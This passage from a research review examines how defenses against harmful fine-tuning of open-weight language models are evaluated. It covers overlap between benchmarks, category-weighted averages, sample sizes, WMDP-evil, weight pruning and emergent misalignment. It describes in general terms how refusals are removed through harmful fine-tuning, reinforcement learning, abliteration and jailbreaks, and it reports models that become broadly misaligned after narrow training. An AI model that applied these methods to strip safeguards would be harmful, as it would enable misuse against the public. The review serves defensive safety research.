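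The main results use only StrongREJECT prompts. To justify this, Hossain and colleagues checked whether attacks that raised the StrongREJECT score also raised scores on three other test sets. The correlations were 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which comes from the same work by Qi, Zeng and colleagues as HEx-PHI. An attack that does more damage on StrongREJECT therefore tends to do more on the other sets. But a correlation of 0.54 still allows two defenses to rank in the opposite order on Policy-Eval, so it supports a general ranking better than a claim about any single defense.

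Choosing the settings by StrongREJECT score also favors that set of questions. The highest-scoring of 40 attempts will sometimes be one that happened to suit those questions. Its score is a sensible measure of what an attacker could achieve on such requests, but it may overstate the harm on other requests.

*TamperBench* also reports results with a second judge, a small Gemma model that can run locally. The first judge, GPT-4o-mini, followed a scoring guide that covers whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The defense CRL trains a model to keep its internal activations on harmful and harmless text apart. Averaged over the malicious attacks, CRL scored 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini, the same as the undefended model. With the Gemma judge it scored 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, so whether CRL has a small benefit or none depends on the judge.

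Most of the broader patterns held with both judges. This is weaker confirmation than two independent judges would provide, because the Gemma model was trained on scores from the same guide.

### HEx-PHI is not always unfamiliar

HEx-PHI is often a convenient source of prompts from outside BeaverTails. Whether its prompts are new to the attacked model depends on the attack data, which in several studies was closely related to HEx-PHI.

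Hsiung et al. and An et al. both attacked models with PureBad and tested them on HEx-PHI. Both sets come from Qi, Zeng et al., who drew PureBad and part of HEx-PHI from the same red-team dataset without repeating any questions. After a PureBad attack, the HEx-PHI prompts from that dataset are therefore closer to a new sample of familiar material than to an independent test.

Rosati and colleagues reported in 2024 that the attack examples were not public, so outside researchers could not then check the two sets for close paraphrases.

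Rosati and colleagues trained on HEx-PHI itself, and their paper is unclear about which questions they used to test the result. RepNoise reached a harmfulness score of 0.01 once its defense data also came from HEx-PHI. The paper describes this score as measured "on the held-out 100 samples used for a HEX-PHI attack", which could mean that the test prompts were the attacker's own training questions. Elsewhere it states that tests after an attack always used unseen samples. If the 100 attack questions were also the test prompts, the attacked model had already seen every question, and a HEx-PHI score would mean almost the opposite of what it means after a BeaverTails attack.

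### What recent studies use

The table lists the harmful material used in seven studies from 2025 and 2026. Where a study compares several defenses, the second column gives the data for the main defense.

| Study | Defense data | Attack data | Test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues, 2025 | BeaverTails questions with safe answers | PureBad | HEx-PHI | BeaverTails moderation model |
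| Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, on RepNoise | BeaverTails | BeaverTails; 100 harmless examples | BeaverTails; HEx-PHI; SORRY-Bench | RepNoise classifier; GPT-4; fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
| *Antibody*, 2026 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails-Evaluation | BeaverTails moderation model |
| BECON, 2026 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails; PureBad | BeaverTails-Evaluation | BeaverTails moderation model |
| PATCHER, 2026 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails; PKU-SafeRLHF; Toxic-DPO | BeaverTails; AdvBench; HEx-PHI | Qwen3-Max |
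| TokenBuncher, 2026 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails; SORRY-Bench | HarmBench; StrongREJECT | BeaverDam-7B; Llama-3.1-70B |
| TamperBench, 2026 (earlier version: SafeTuneBed, 2025) | Depends on the defense | Depends on the attack | StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini; fine-tuned Gemma |

TamperBench and SafeTuneBed are two versions of the same work, so they share a row and don't count as independent examples of current practice. *Antibody* and BECON also share researchers and, very probably, data.

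In six of the seven rows, the defense data comes from BeaverTails, and five rows use a judge trained on it. Two of those five, Hsiung and colleagues and TokenBuncher, take all their test prompts from other sources. This makes them less dependent on BeaverTails, but they still use a model trained on it to classify which answers are harmful.

The PATCHER paper came closest to separating the effects of attack data, test prompts and judge, because it tested every combination of three attack datasets and three prompt sets with one judge. Rescoring the BeaverTails attack with other judges reduced PATCHER's average advantage over ordinary safety training more than switching the attack data from BeaverTails to Toxic-DPO did.

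## Harm categories, averages and domains the attacker chooses

Nearly all the harmful scores so far are averages over many kinds of request. Such an average can hide a failure just as an average over attacks can, because an attacker may want help with only one kind. In an invented example, a test has 14 harm categories with the same number of questions in each. A defended model scores 0.05 in 13 categories and 0.75 in the last. Its average is

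$$
\frac{13 \times 0.05 + 0.75}{14} = 0.10
$$

A model that scores 0.10 in every category has the same average, although it is far safer against someone interested in the last category.

More generally, let *w*<sub>c</sub> be the share of test questions in category *c* and *S*<sub>c</sub> the model's score on them. Since no score can be negative,

$$
S = \sum_{c} w_c\, S_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S_c \le \frac{S}{w_c}
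$$

If 14 categories of equal size average 0.10, their scores add up to 1.4. The maximum score is 1, so any one category could have failed completely. The average would have to be below 0.036 to guarantee that every category scored under 0.5. RepNoise averaged 0.12 after the strongest BeaverTails attack, so it could have failed completely in any one category with less than 12% of the questions. This is unlikely for the five kinds of harm that were withheld from the defense and then used in attacks, because RepNoise's scores against those attacks were low.

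### Which harms dominate BeaverTails

The categories in BeaverTails are far from equal. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, counted the labels in the larger release:

| Harm category | Training entries | Test entries | Share of test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 9,045 | 28.5% |
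| Non-violent unethical behavior | 59,992 | 6,729 | 21.2% |
| Financial and property crime, theft | 28,769 | 3,390 | 10.7% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | 2,973 | 9.4% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 24,006 | 2,772 | 8.7% |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | 1,853 | 5.8% |
| Privacy violation | 14,774 | 1,743 | 5.5% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 981 | 3.1% |
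| Sexually explicit content | 6,876 | 741 | 2.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 440 | 1.4% |
| Misinformation on ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | 408 | 1.3% |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,457 | 278 | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 2,024 | 232 | 0.7% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 176 | 0.6% |

An entry can have several labels, so the label counts add up to more than the number of entries. Two categories account for half of the test labels, while the five smallest together account for less than 5%. In a random sample of unsafe entries, about 1% would have the child-abuse label. If a model went from refusing all of those questions to answering all of them, its average would rise by about one percentage point.

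The mix of categories can also change the average when the model's behavior stays the same. Before testing their own method, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a Llama-2-7B model 150 to 200 questions from each of three BeaverTails categories. GPT-4 judged 80% of its answers unsafe for child abuse, 83% for terrorism and 57% for hate speech. These rates average 73% if the categories are weighted equally, but 60% if they are weighted by their number of BeaverTails test entries, because hate speech has more than six times as many entries as the other two combined.

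BeaverTails-Evaluation has 50 questions in each category, so all categories have equal weight. Child abuse makes up 7% of this set, so a weakness there would raise the score more than in a random sample from the test file. Equal weights aren't necessarily right either, since the harms differ in severity and in how often people ask about them. Under the worst-case standard, only the highest category score matters.

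### How many questions a comparison needs

Scores for separate categories rest on fewer questions, so they are less precise. If a model answers a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind harmfully, the standard error of its score on *n* randomly chosen ones is

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}
$$

The table applies this to a harmful score of 10%. The last column gives the smallest gap between two models scoring near 10% that would be fairly clear evidence of a difference, taken as two standard errors of the difference. This calculation assumes the two models' results are independent. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

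| Questions | Example | Standard error, points | Smallest clear gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One area of HEx-PHI | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 50 | One category of BeaverTails-Evaluation | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| 64 | A small random sample | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| 330 | All of HEx-PHI | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | A large random sample | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Thirty questions per category are enough to expose the failure in the invented example, where one category scored 0.75 and the rest 0.05, but too few to establish that a defense scoring 7% on malware is better than one scoring 13%. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 30 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten questions per category, as in Ji and colleagues' 140-prompt safety check, it could be as high as 26%.

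Picking out the worst category introduces another error. Suppose a model's true rate is 10% in all 14 categories of BeaverTails-Evaluation. Its highest category score would still average about 18% by chance. A researcher who finds one weak category should therefore retest it with new questions before concluding that the defense has a gap there.

Published error margins often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues report a HEx-PHI score of 4.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 points from five runs. All five runs used the same 330 questions, so the interval mainly reflects variation in the model's answers. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the choice of questions adds a margin of about 2.2 points.

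Reducing the standard error to two points in each category would take 225 questions per category, or 3,150 in all. BeaverTails doesn't have enough questions for every category. The test file of its larger release has only 176 entries labeled child abuse, and some of those probably share a question.

### A sample of 64 and a sample of 1,000

Two studies made opposite choices about sample size. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested SpecDef, a defense that rewrites some of a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but further training tends to break the model. The study checked the model every ten steps to measure how many training steps an attack needs. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six other defenses on four models and continued each attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful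 BeaverTails pairs.

| | *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* | *A Few Steps Further* |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 64 from BeaverTails, chosen at random for each check | 1,000 from BeaverTails, stratified by category and the same at every check |
| Harmful score | Share of answers that the RepNoise classifier rates above 0.6 | Mean grade from 0 to 1 by a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge |
| Checks | Every 10 steps | 21 over 3,375 steps |
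| Random seeds | 3 | 1 |

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose a small classifier because frequent checks with a larger judge would have taken too long. They stopped an attack once the harmful score passed 60% or the model's language broke down. Their sample of 64 questions is large enough to show a rise from near zero to 60% clearly. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B passed 60% after 63 steps on average.

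The exact step is less certain because the standard error near the threshold is about six points. A model with a true rate of 52% has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing 60% at any given check, so with repeated checks the attack will probably be stopped too early. This matters little when the score is rising fast, but it could make a slow attack look faster than it is.

A sample of 64 questions also provides almost no information about rare harms. If the questions are drawn in the same category proportions as the larger release, more than half of such samples will contain none about child abuse.

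Zloczower and colleagues can measure much smaller differences. All 72 of their attacks on defended models raised the harmful score above its value at release, by 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. Each score's standard error could be as large as 0.016, so these results can't rank the six defenses. They do support the conclusion that none of the six made much difference in this setting by the end of the attack.

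The precision may be lower than the number of prompts suggests. Zloczower and colleagues drew their sample from what they describe as 18,189 unsafe prompts in the test split, but the entire larger release has only 16,851 different questions. Those prompts must therefore include repeats, and the sample may too. Adding questions also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which has been large for RepNoise and can't be measured from a single seed.

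Stratifying by category makes the sample more balanced, but Zloczower and colleagues report only averages and don't give the number of prompts per category. Their best result came from VAA, a defense that gives extra weight in training to the group of safety examples the model currently handles worse. On the model Zephyr-7B-β, its score never rose above 0.069. If the 14 categories were equal in size, that average could still include a score of 0.97 in one category and zero in the rest. Nothing in the study suggests such a failure, but scores by category would show whether one occurred, and they could be calculated from the existing graded answers.

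### A defense built for one domain

None of the 14 BeaverTails categories is specific to biological weapons. The nearest are terrorism and the broad category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. Researchers who worry about expert misuse therefore use other tests, most often WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 408 on chemical security and 1,987 on cybersecurity. A high score indicates specialist knowledge that could help with an attack, though carrying one out takes far more than answering exam questions.

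TAR's released models are meant to score near 25% on biosecurity questions, the score expected from guessing, even after fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues also tested the models on biosecurity knowledge and school mathematics. The table shows these results beside the HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench scores given earlier. The WMDP column uses the benchmark's standard question format.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity, correct | HEx-PHI, harmful | SORRY-Bench, harmful | GSM8K, correct |
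|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 4.3% | 22.2% | 74.4% |
| First TAR model | 24.0% | 29.9% | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Second TAR model | 28.1% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 4.8% |

Both TAR models did far worse on the biosecurity questions, as intended, but complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. Even the second model's 14.5-point increase on HEx-PHI is much too large to be explained by which 330 questions were chosen. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra training undid some of the models' earlier safety training.

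These results show that a defense can succeed on its own domain's benchmark while making the model less safe elsewhere, but not that protection always stays within one domain. The training also did broad damage, and mathematics scores were near zero because the answers were often nonsense. A less destructive defense of the same domain might have left the refusals intact. TAR's developers made a separate version to preserve refusals, but Qi, Wei and colleagues didn't test it because its reported benefit was marginal. Nobody had attacked the models in this table, so the scores measure a side effect of building the defense rather than its resistance to training on other kinds of harm.

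In another experiment, Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked the second TAR model by fine-tuning it on biology text, then tested it in all three WMDP domains. With some settings and random seeds, its accuracy recovered in chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. Fine-tuning only on text that TAR was not meant to suppress could have the same effect. An attacker interested in one domain may therefore not need training data from it, at least when the defense has left the knowledge in the model.

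### WMDP-evil

WMDP's neutral phrasing makes it a poor test of refusals. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 71.1% of the biosecurity questions correctly without any attack on its safety training. Feng and colleagues therefore rewrote WMDP material with an openly malicious context and called the result WMDP-evil. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so a model can score low because it refuses, lacks the knowledge or writes gibberish.

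Feng and colleagues used this test to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the more common attack, in which the model learns to imitate harmful answers. Both attacks used the same BeaverTails questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with BeaverDam judging the HarmBench and StrongREJECT answers:

| Attack | HarmBench, harmful | StrongREJECT, harmful | WMDP-evil, correct | GSM8K, correct |
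|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% | 5.75% | 14.96% | 89.40% |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 22.75% | 30.03% | 30.35% | 87.60% |
| Supervised, middle learning rate | 38.25% | 65.50% | 52.08% | 33.20% |
| Supervised, highest learning rate | 44.00% | 68.05% | 11.80% | 49.40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.00% | 78.59% | 65.34% | 89.20% |

The middle and highest learning rates gave similar StrongREJECT scores, but the model answered 52% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly after the attack at the middle rate and only 12% after the attack at the highest rate, which is fewer than before any attack. Judging by the two harmfulness scores alone, the highest rate would seem to have produced the more dangerous model, but that model was nearly useless for expert requests.

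It isn't clear why. The model did better at school mathematics after the highest-rate attack than after the middle one, which counts against the obvious explanation, a general loss of ability. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct didn't show the same collapse. Raising the learning rate from lowest to middle increased its StrongREJECT score from 33% to 65% but left its WMDP-evil score at 42%, so the two kinds of score can diverge in more than one way.

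Reinforcement learning produced the highest WMDP-evil score on all three models that Feng and colleagues attacked, between 50% and 65%. Its training questions came from BeaverTails and included no harmful answers to imitate. The attack therefore probably made the models use knowledge they already had, rather than teaching them much new information.

A defense can also protect against one kind of request better than another. After reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues' first attempt at a defense, before TokenBuncher, lowered the 7B model's StrongREJECT score from 78.59% to 42.49%, preventing half of the increase caused by the attack. On WMDP-evil, it lowered the score from 65.34% to 56.44%, preventing less than a fifth of the increase. It prevented only about an eighth of the increase on HarmBench, so the difference isn't simply between everyday and expert questions.

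Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher kept WMDP-evil accuracy below the level of the unattacked model, while accuracy still rose with the other defenses they tested. This is strong evidence that the attack failed to produce a capable assistant for such requests, but weaker evidence that the model still refused them, since its answers may have turned into gibberish. Either outcome is a success for a defender worried about expert misuse.

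### Everyday questions as a substitute for expert ones

Using BeaverTails questions to represent all harmful requests assumes that willingness to help is what matters. For expert requests, the model also has to be right:

$$
P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})
$$

For a request to write an insulting message, the second factor, competence, is close to 1 for almost any fluent model. For a question that needs specialist training, it may be close to 0 even when the model complies every time. Tests with everyday questions mostly measure the first factor, compliance, so they can overstate the danger of a model that an attack has made compliant but incompetent. The highest-rate attack on Qwen2.5-7B probably had this effect.

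They can also understate the danger. A model may refuse crude requests and still answer an expert question that looks like ordinary science, as the original Llama model did with WMDP. An attacker with some training can often word a question innocently. A defense that only preserves refusals would not prevent this, whichever harmful questions its developers used.

Defenders can instead filter the pretraining data to try to keep the knowledge out of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give more durable protection. Filtering doesn't seem to do so for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They also note that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's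 gpt-oss. If this pattern holds, a test with everyday questions would miss the main benefit of filtering, because the filtered model might comply as readily as any other while knowing less.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on 1,020 WMDP biosecurity questions and tested them on 255 others. At the highest learning rate, a model whose developers had filtered its original training text took 126 steps to pass 60% accuracy. Nine models with other defenses, including TAR and RepNoise, took an average of 20 to 66 steps, depending on the defense. The filtered model comes from a different model family, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference.

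This test also uses familiar prompts, since the attack and test questions come from the same benchmark. An undefended Llama model improved from 48% to above 60% in as few as 10 steps, which seems too fast for it to have learned much biology. Part of the gain probably came from the model getting used to the question format, so the number of steps may understate how long an attacker would need to recover knowledge that a model really lacks.

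## Whether harmful compliance has one mechanism or many

If one internal mechanism produces compliance with every kind of harmful request, an attacker could train a model on hate speech and then get the model's help with malware. A defender who used BeaverTails to protect that mechanism could also cover kinds of harm missing from BeaverTails. If each kind of harm has its own mechanism, defenders need separate data and a separate test for each one.

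The two consequences don't have to go together. Harmful training may spread easily from one category to another even if protection doesn't.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They set a small number of weights to zero in each of three models and checked which abilities got worse.

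To find the weights, they had a jailbroken copy of each model answer AdvBench requests. They used 412 of the answers for the search and kept 100 for choosing settings. For each weight *w*, they computed

$$
s(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}
$$

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the harmful answers. Setting the weight to zero changes this error by about −*s(w)*, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps produce those answers. They also scored every weight on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, to find the weights that matter for ordinary work. They then removed the weights that ranked high for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

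The test prompts came from five HEx-PHI categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The StrongREJECT classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, and the harmful score is the mean rating. Each cell gives the score before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300, 0.036 | 0.204, 0.083 | 0.224, 0.153 |
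| Requests in an encoded form | Model can't decode them | 0.139, 0.016 | 0.112, 0.027 |
| Optimized text added to the request | 0.281, 0.002 | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238, 0.001 | 0.150, 0.001 | 0.337, 0.002 |

Pruning worked least well against fine-tuning, where it prevented only a third of the harm in the largest model. A harder test combined two jailbreaks by removing the weights behind refusals and supplying the first words of a harmful answer. The pruned models scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46, in the order of the table, while the unpruned Llama model scored 0.67 under the same attack. Pruning therefore clearly reduced harmful answering but left a good deal of it in two of the three models.

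The result also depended on the source of the test prompts. On held-out AdvBench requests, pruning could lower the Llama model's score under the combined attack by 97%, compared with 48% on HEx-PHI. The AdvBench figure comes from the best of many settings, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, a test on AdvBench alone would have made the removed weights seem to account for more of the mechanism than they do.

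### Transfer between categories

To test whether different categories of harm share a mechanism, Orgad and colleagues repeated the search with one category at a time. A language model labeled the AdvBench requests, and the researchers kept those that belonged to one category but not a second. They checked the selection by hand and ran the experiment only if at least 50 examples remained. After pruning, they tested the model on HEx-PHI prompts from the second category, excluding any that also belonged to the first. For example, a test of transfer from malware to privacy could not include a request for malware that steals personal data.

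This filter also reduces overlap between the pruning and test questions. HEx-PHI includes some AdvBench prompts, but the filter should have excluded the originals of any in the test category from the pruning data.

Under the combined attack, pruning the weights found with any single category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. Pruning with malware data, for instance, impaired answers involving hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The weights for different categories also overlapped substantially with each other but barely overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

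Several controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed almost nothing. Removing the next weights in the ranking helped, but less than removing the top ones. When the researchers targeted factual knowledge instead, harmful answering declined along with it, so the method can't cleanly isolate every ability.

The common component may still be narrower than "harmfulness". All the pruning data paired blunt requests with compliant answers from a jailbroken model, so some of the shared weights may support that style of answer. Pruning also affected harmless requests on sensitive topics, raising the Llama model's refusal rate on ordinary personal finance questions from 2.3% to 70.1%.

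Orgad and colleagues show that the weights are necessary for much of the harmful behavior, but not that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only these weights collapses, so the full mechanism must include general language ability. The separation also seems to depend on safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed little separation once its refusals were gone. It also did not appear in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the size that PATCHER's developers used. A finding about larger models may therefore not explain how well a defense works on a small one.

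### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow domain makes a model behave badly across many others. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give malicious advice about a marriage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, because the model misbehaves even when the user asks for nothing harmful. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a hidden "persona", some think the model learns an intent implied by the data, and others think the training process itself favors broad changes.

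Orgad and colleagues also applied their pruning method to models before training each one on 5,000 examples involving bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions and counted the answers that were misaligned, coherent and outside the training domain. Removing weights found with one domain usually reduced the spread of misalignment from training on another, but the pruned models still learned the bad advice in their own domain.

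However, removing the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. So there may be two mechanisms, each shared across topics but causing a different failure. Evidence that bad advice spreads to other topics doesn't by itself show that the loss of refusals spreads too.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. Some questions seem more susceptible than others even before the training, so testing only a few could give a misleading picture of the model's overall misalignment.

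Two other studies measure the loss of refusals directly. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using reinforcement learning on just eight requests from a single harm category. They ran the attack separately for six categories, including deception, security risks and violence, and tested each attacked model on 16 categories. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. The overall mean was about 4.6, and scores were only slightly lower outside the category used for training. The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests.

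This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need examples of every kind of harm. It is weaker evidence that all categories are equally easy to unlock, because the scores are too close to the maximum to show much difference between categories. A milder attack might show that some are harder to unlock. Kabir and Tiganj also trained each model only once.

Harmful training data from outside a domain can even increase harmful compliance in that domain more than data from within it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on three sets of 300 harmful examples. Two sets dealt with harmful code, and the third, from LLM-LAT, contained general harmful instructions. After training on the general set, the model gave harmful answers to between 91.63% and 98.48% of requests on three tests of malicious code. After training on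 either code set, it gave harmful answers less often on every test.

The sets may differ in more than their topics. LLM-LAT's answers might be more compliant, and a general collection could include some requests about hacking. Still, the result counts against the assumption that the most dangerous attack data must resemble the test prompts.

### The same score from different changes

A mechanism shared by many categories can still be open to different kinds of attack. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used 10 explicitly harmful examples, and the other used the 10 examples from Qi, Zeng and colleagues that give the model a new identity as an obedient assistant. Both attacks raised the model's mean harmfulness grade on HEx-PHI from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, and GPT-4 gave about 75% of the answers the worst grade.

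The two attacks changed the model's internals differently. Leong and colleagues found the direction in the original model's activations that best separates harmful from harmless requests, then checked whether it still separated them after each attack. It did in the model given a new identity. In the model trained on explicitly harmful examples, it still did in the middle layers, but much less well after layer 19 of 32. The explicit attack seems to interrupt the signal that a request is harmful, while the identity attack seems to leave the signal in place but stop it from leading to a refusal.

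Tian and colleagues seem to contradict the first half of this. In the late layers of three models that had undergone explicit harmful training, they could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even though each model complied with at least 96.97% of harmful requests on one test. The results may differ because Leong and colleagues kept the direction they had found in the original model, whereas Tian and colleagues searched for a new one after the attack. Both results could hold if the attack changes the information into a form that the rest of the model no longer uses.

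Kabir and Tiganj also found differences between three kinds of attack: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, and abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress a direction linked to refusal. All three produced nearly the highest possible harmfulness grades. Restoring the original refusal direction repaired much of the damage from abliteration and some from reinforcement learning, but almost none from supervised fine-tuning.

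Another of their tests asked the attacked models to reflect on safety before answering. Qwen's grade fell from 5.0 to 1.0 after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Llama's fell about equally after the two attacks, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reflection helps after reinforcement learning but hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

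These comparisons are between attacks, not harm categories. They suggest that a defense needs to be tested against several kinds of attack, which is different from collecting data on every kind of harm.

Evidence of differences between categories comes from Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For each of 11 categories, they computed the average difference *v*<sub>c</sub> between a model's activations on harmful requests and on closely matched harmless ones. They computed a general difference *v*<sub>g</sub> across all categories in the same way and removed it from each category's own:

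$$
\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g
$$

where *v̂*<sub>g</sub> is *v*<sub>g</sub> scaled to length 1. If harmfulness had only one internal signal, the remainder should carry just the topic. The researchers added each remainder to the model's activations on harmless instructions and asked whether the instruction could cause harm. For hate speech and adult content, the models often changed their answer to yes. For several other categories, little changed. The order of the categories was similar in all three models.

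The remainders also affected harm judgments and refusals differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate-speech remainder raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. For illegal activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%. Most remainders also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, so the category signals probably feed into a shared process rather than operating separately.

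Park and colleagues studied models that nobody had attacked, so their results concern how a model recognizes and refuses harm, not how it writes a harmful answer. A category of harm could have its own warning signal and still share with other categories the weights that produce the answer. In that case, their findings and those of Orgad and colleagues could both be right.

### Willingness and knowledge

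A shared mechanism for compliance can give access only to what a model already knows. To test this, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples from Anthropic's red-team dataset, and the models largely resumed answering harmful requests. Thirty examples could hardly have taught them everything they then wrote about, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

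The recovery was incomplete. After the models were fine-tuned and given the first words of each answer, a language model graded their answers from 1 to 10 on how useful they would be to a malicious user. The median for each unpruned model was 9. The pruned models gave more answers graded 4 or below, some of which had the layout of a harmful answer but no usable content. StrongREJECT often gave these nearly the same score as harmful answers with usable content.

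The pruned models could also still discuss harm. The Llama model's explanations of why AdvBench requests were harmful earned a mean grade of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. It still recognized harmful requests, but it labeled 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely preserved, which fits the explanation grades but overstates how well the Llama model still judged harmless requests.

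Kabir and Tiganj separated compliance from useful content in another way, by combining HarmBench with BabyBLUE, a benchmark that checks whether a harmful answer is valid or made up. The table gives the share of all prompts that led to compliance, the share that led to a compliant and valid answer, and the share of compliant answers that were valid.

| Model and attack | Complied | Complied with valid content | Valid share |
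|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 23.6% | 19.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 54.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama, none | 23.3% | 21.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 30.9% | 67.1% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 66.4% | 82.4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, Llama scored 4.9 out of 5 on AdvBench, but fewer than a third of its answers here were both compliant and valid. The training had badly damaged the model, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%. Part of this damage may be due to the longer training needed to bring its compliance close to that of the reinforcement-learning model.

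A model that keeps its general abilities can also become willing to answer questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama accepted 97.0% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 16.0%. Another 50 training steps that rewarded it for admitting its limits cut this to 2.0%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%. Defenders therefore can't count on an attacked model's answers staying unreliable.

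For expert harms, then, a common mechanism settles only half of the question, because protecting it would leave the knowledge in the model.

### From a shared mechanism to a defense

Even if every harm category depends on the same weights, a defense has to act on those weights and keep working while an attacker trains the model. The pruning method acts on them, but training on 30 examples largely undid it. Orgad and colleagues present it as a way to study models, not as a defense ready for use.

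RepNoise shows that a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee broad protection. It held up when the attacker trained on BeaverTails categories missing from the defense data, as expected if harmful compliance has a shared mechanism, but failed when the attacker trained on HEx-PHI. RepNoise may have disrupted features specific to BeaverTails text, or it may have disrupted a shared mechanism that training on HEx-PHI then rebuilt. Both explanations fit the published scores and the pruning results.

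RepNoise failed to generalize even though its protection clearly depended on changes deep in the network. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed while building the defense, the model's harmful score after the weakest attack was 0.73, compared with 0.08 when they let every layer change. Keeping the last dozen layers fixed made almost no difference.

The location of a mechanism also affects what a defender can do. Orgad and colleagues could remove most refusals by pruning within five to seven consecutive layers, but pruning within a quarter of a model's layers did not fully suppress harmful answering in any model. An attacker trying to remove refusals may therefore have an easier target than a defender trying to remove harmful answering.

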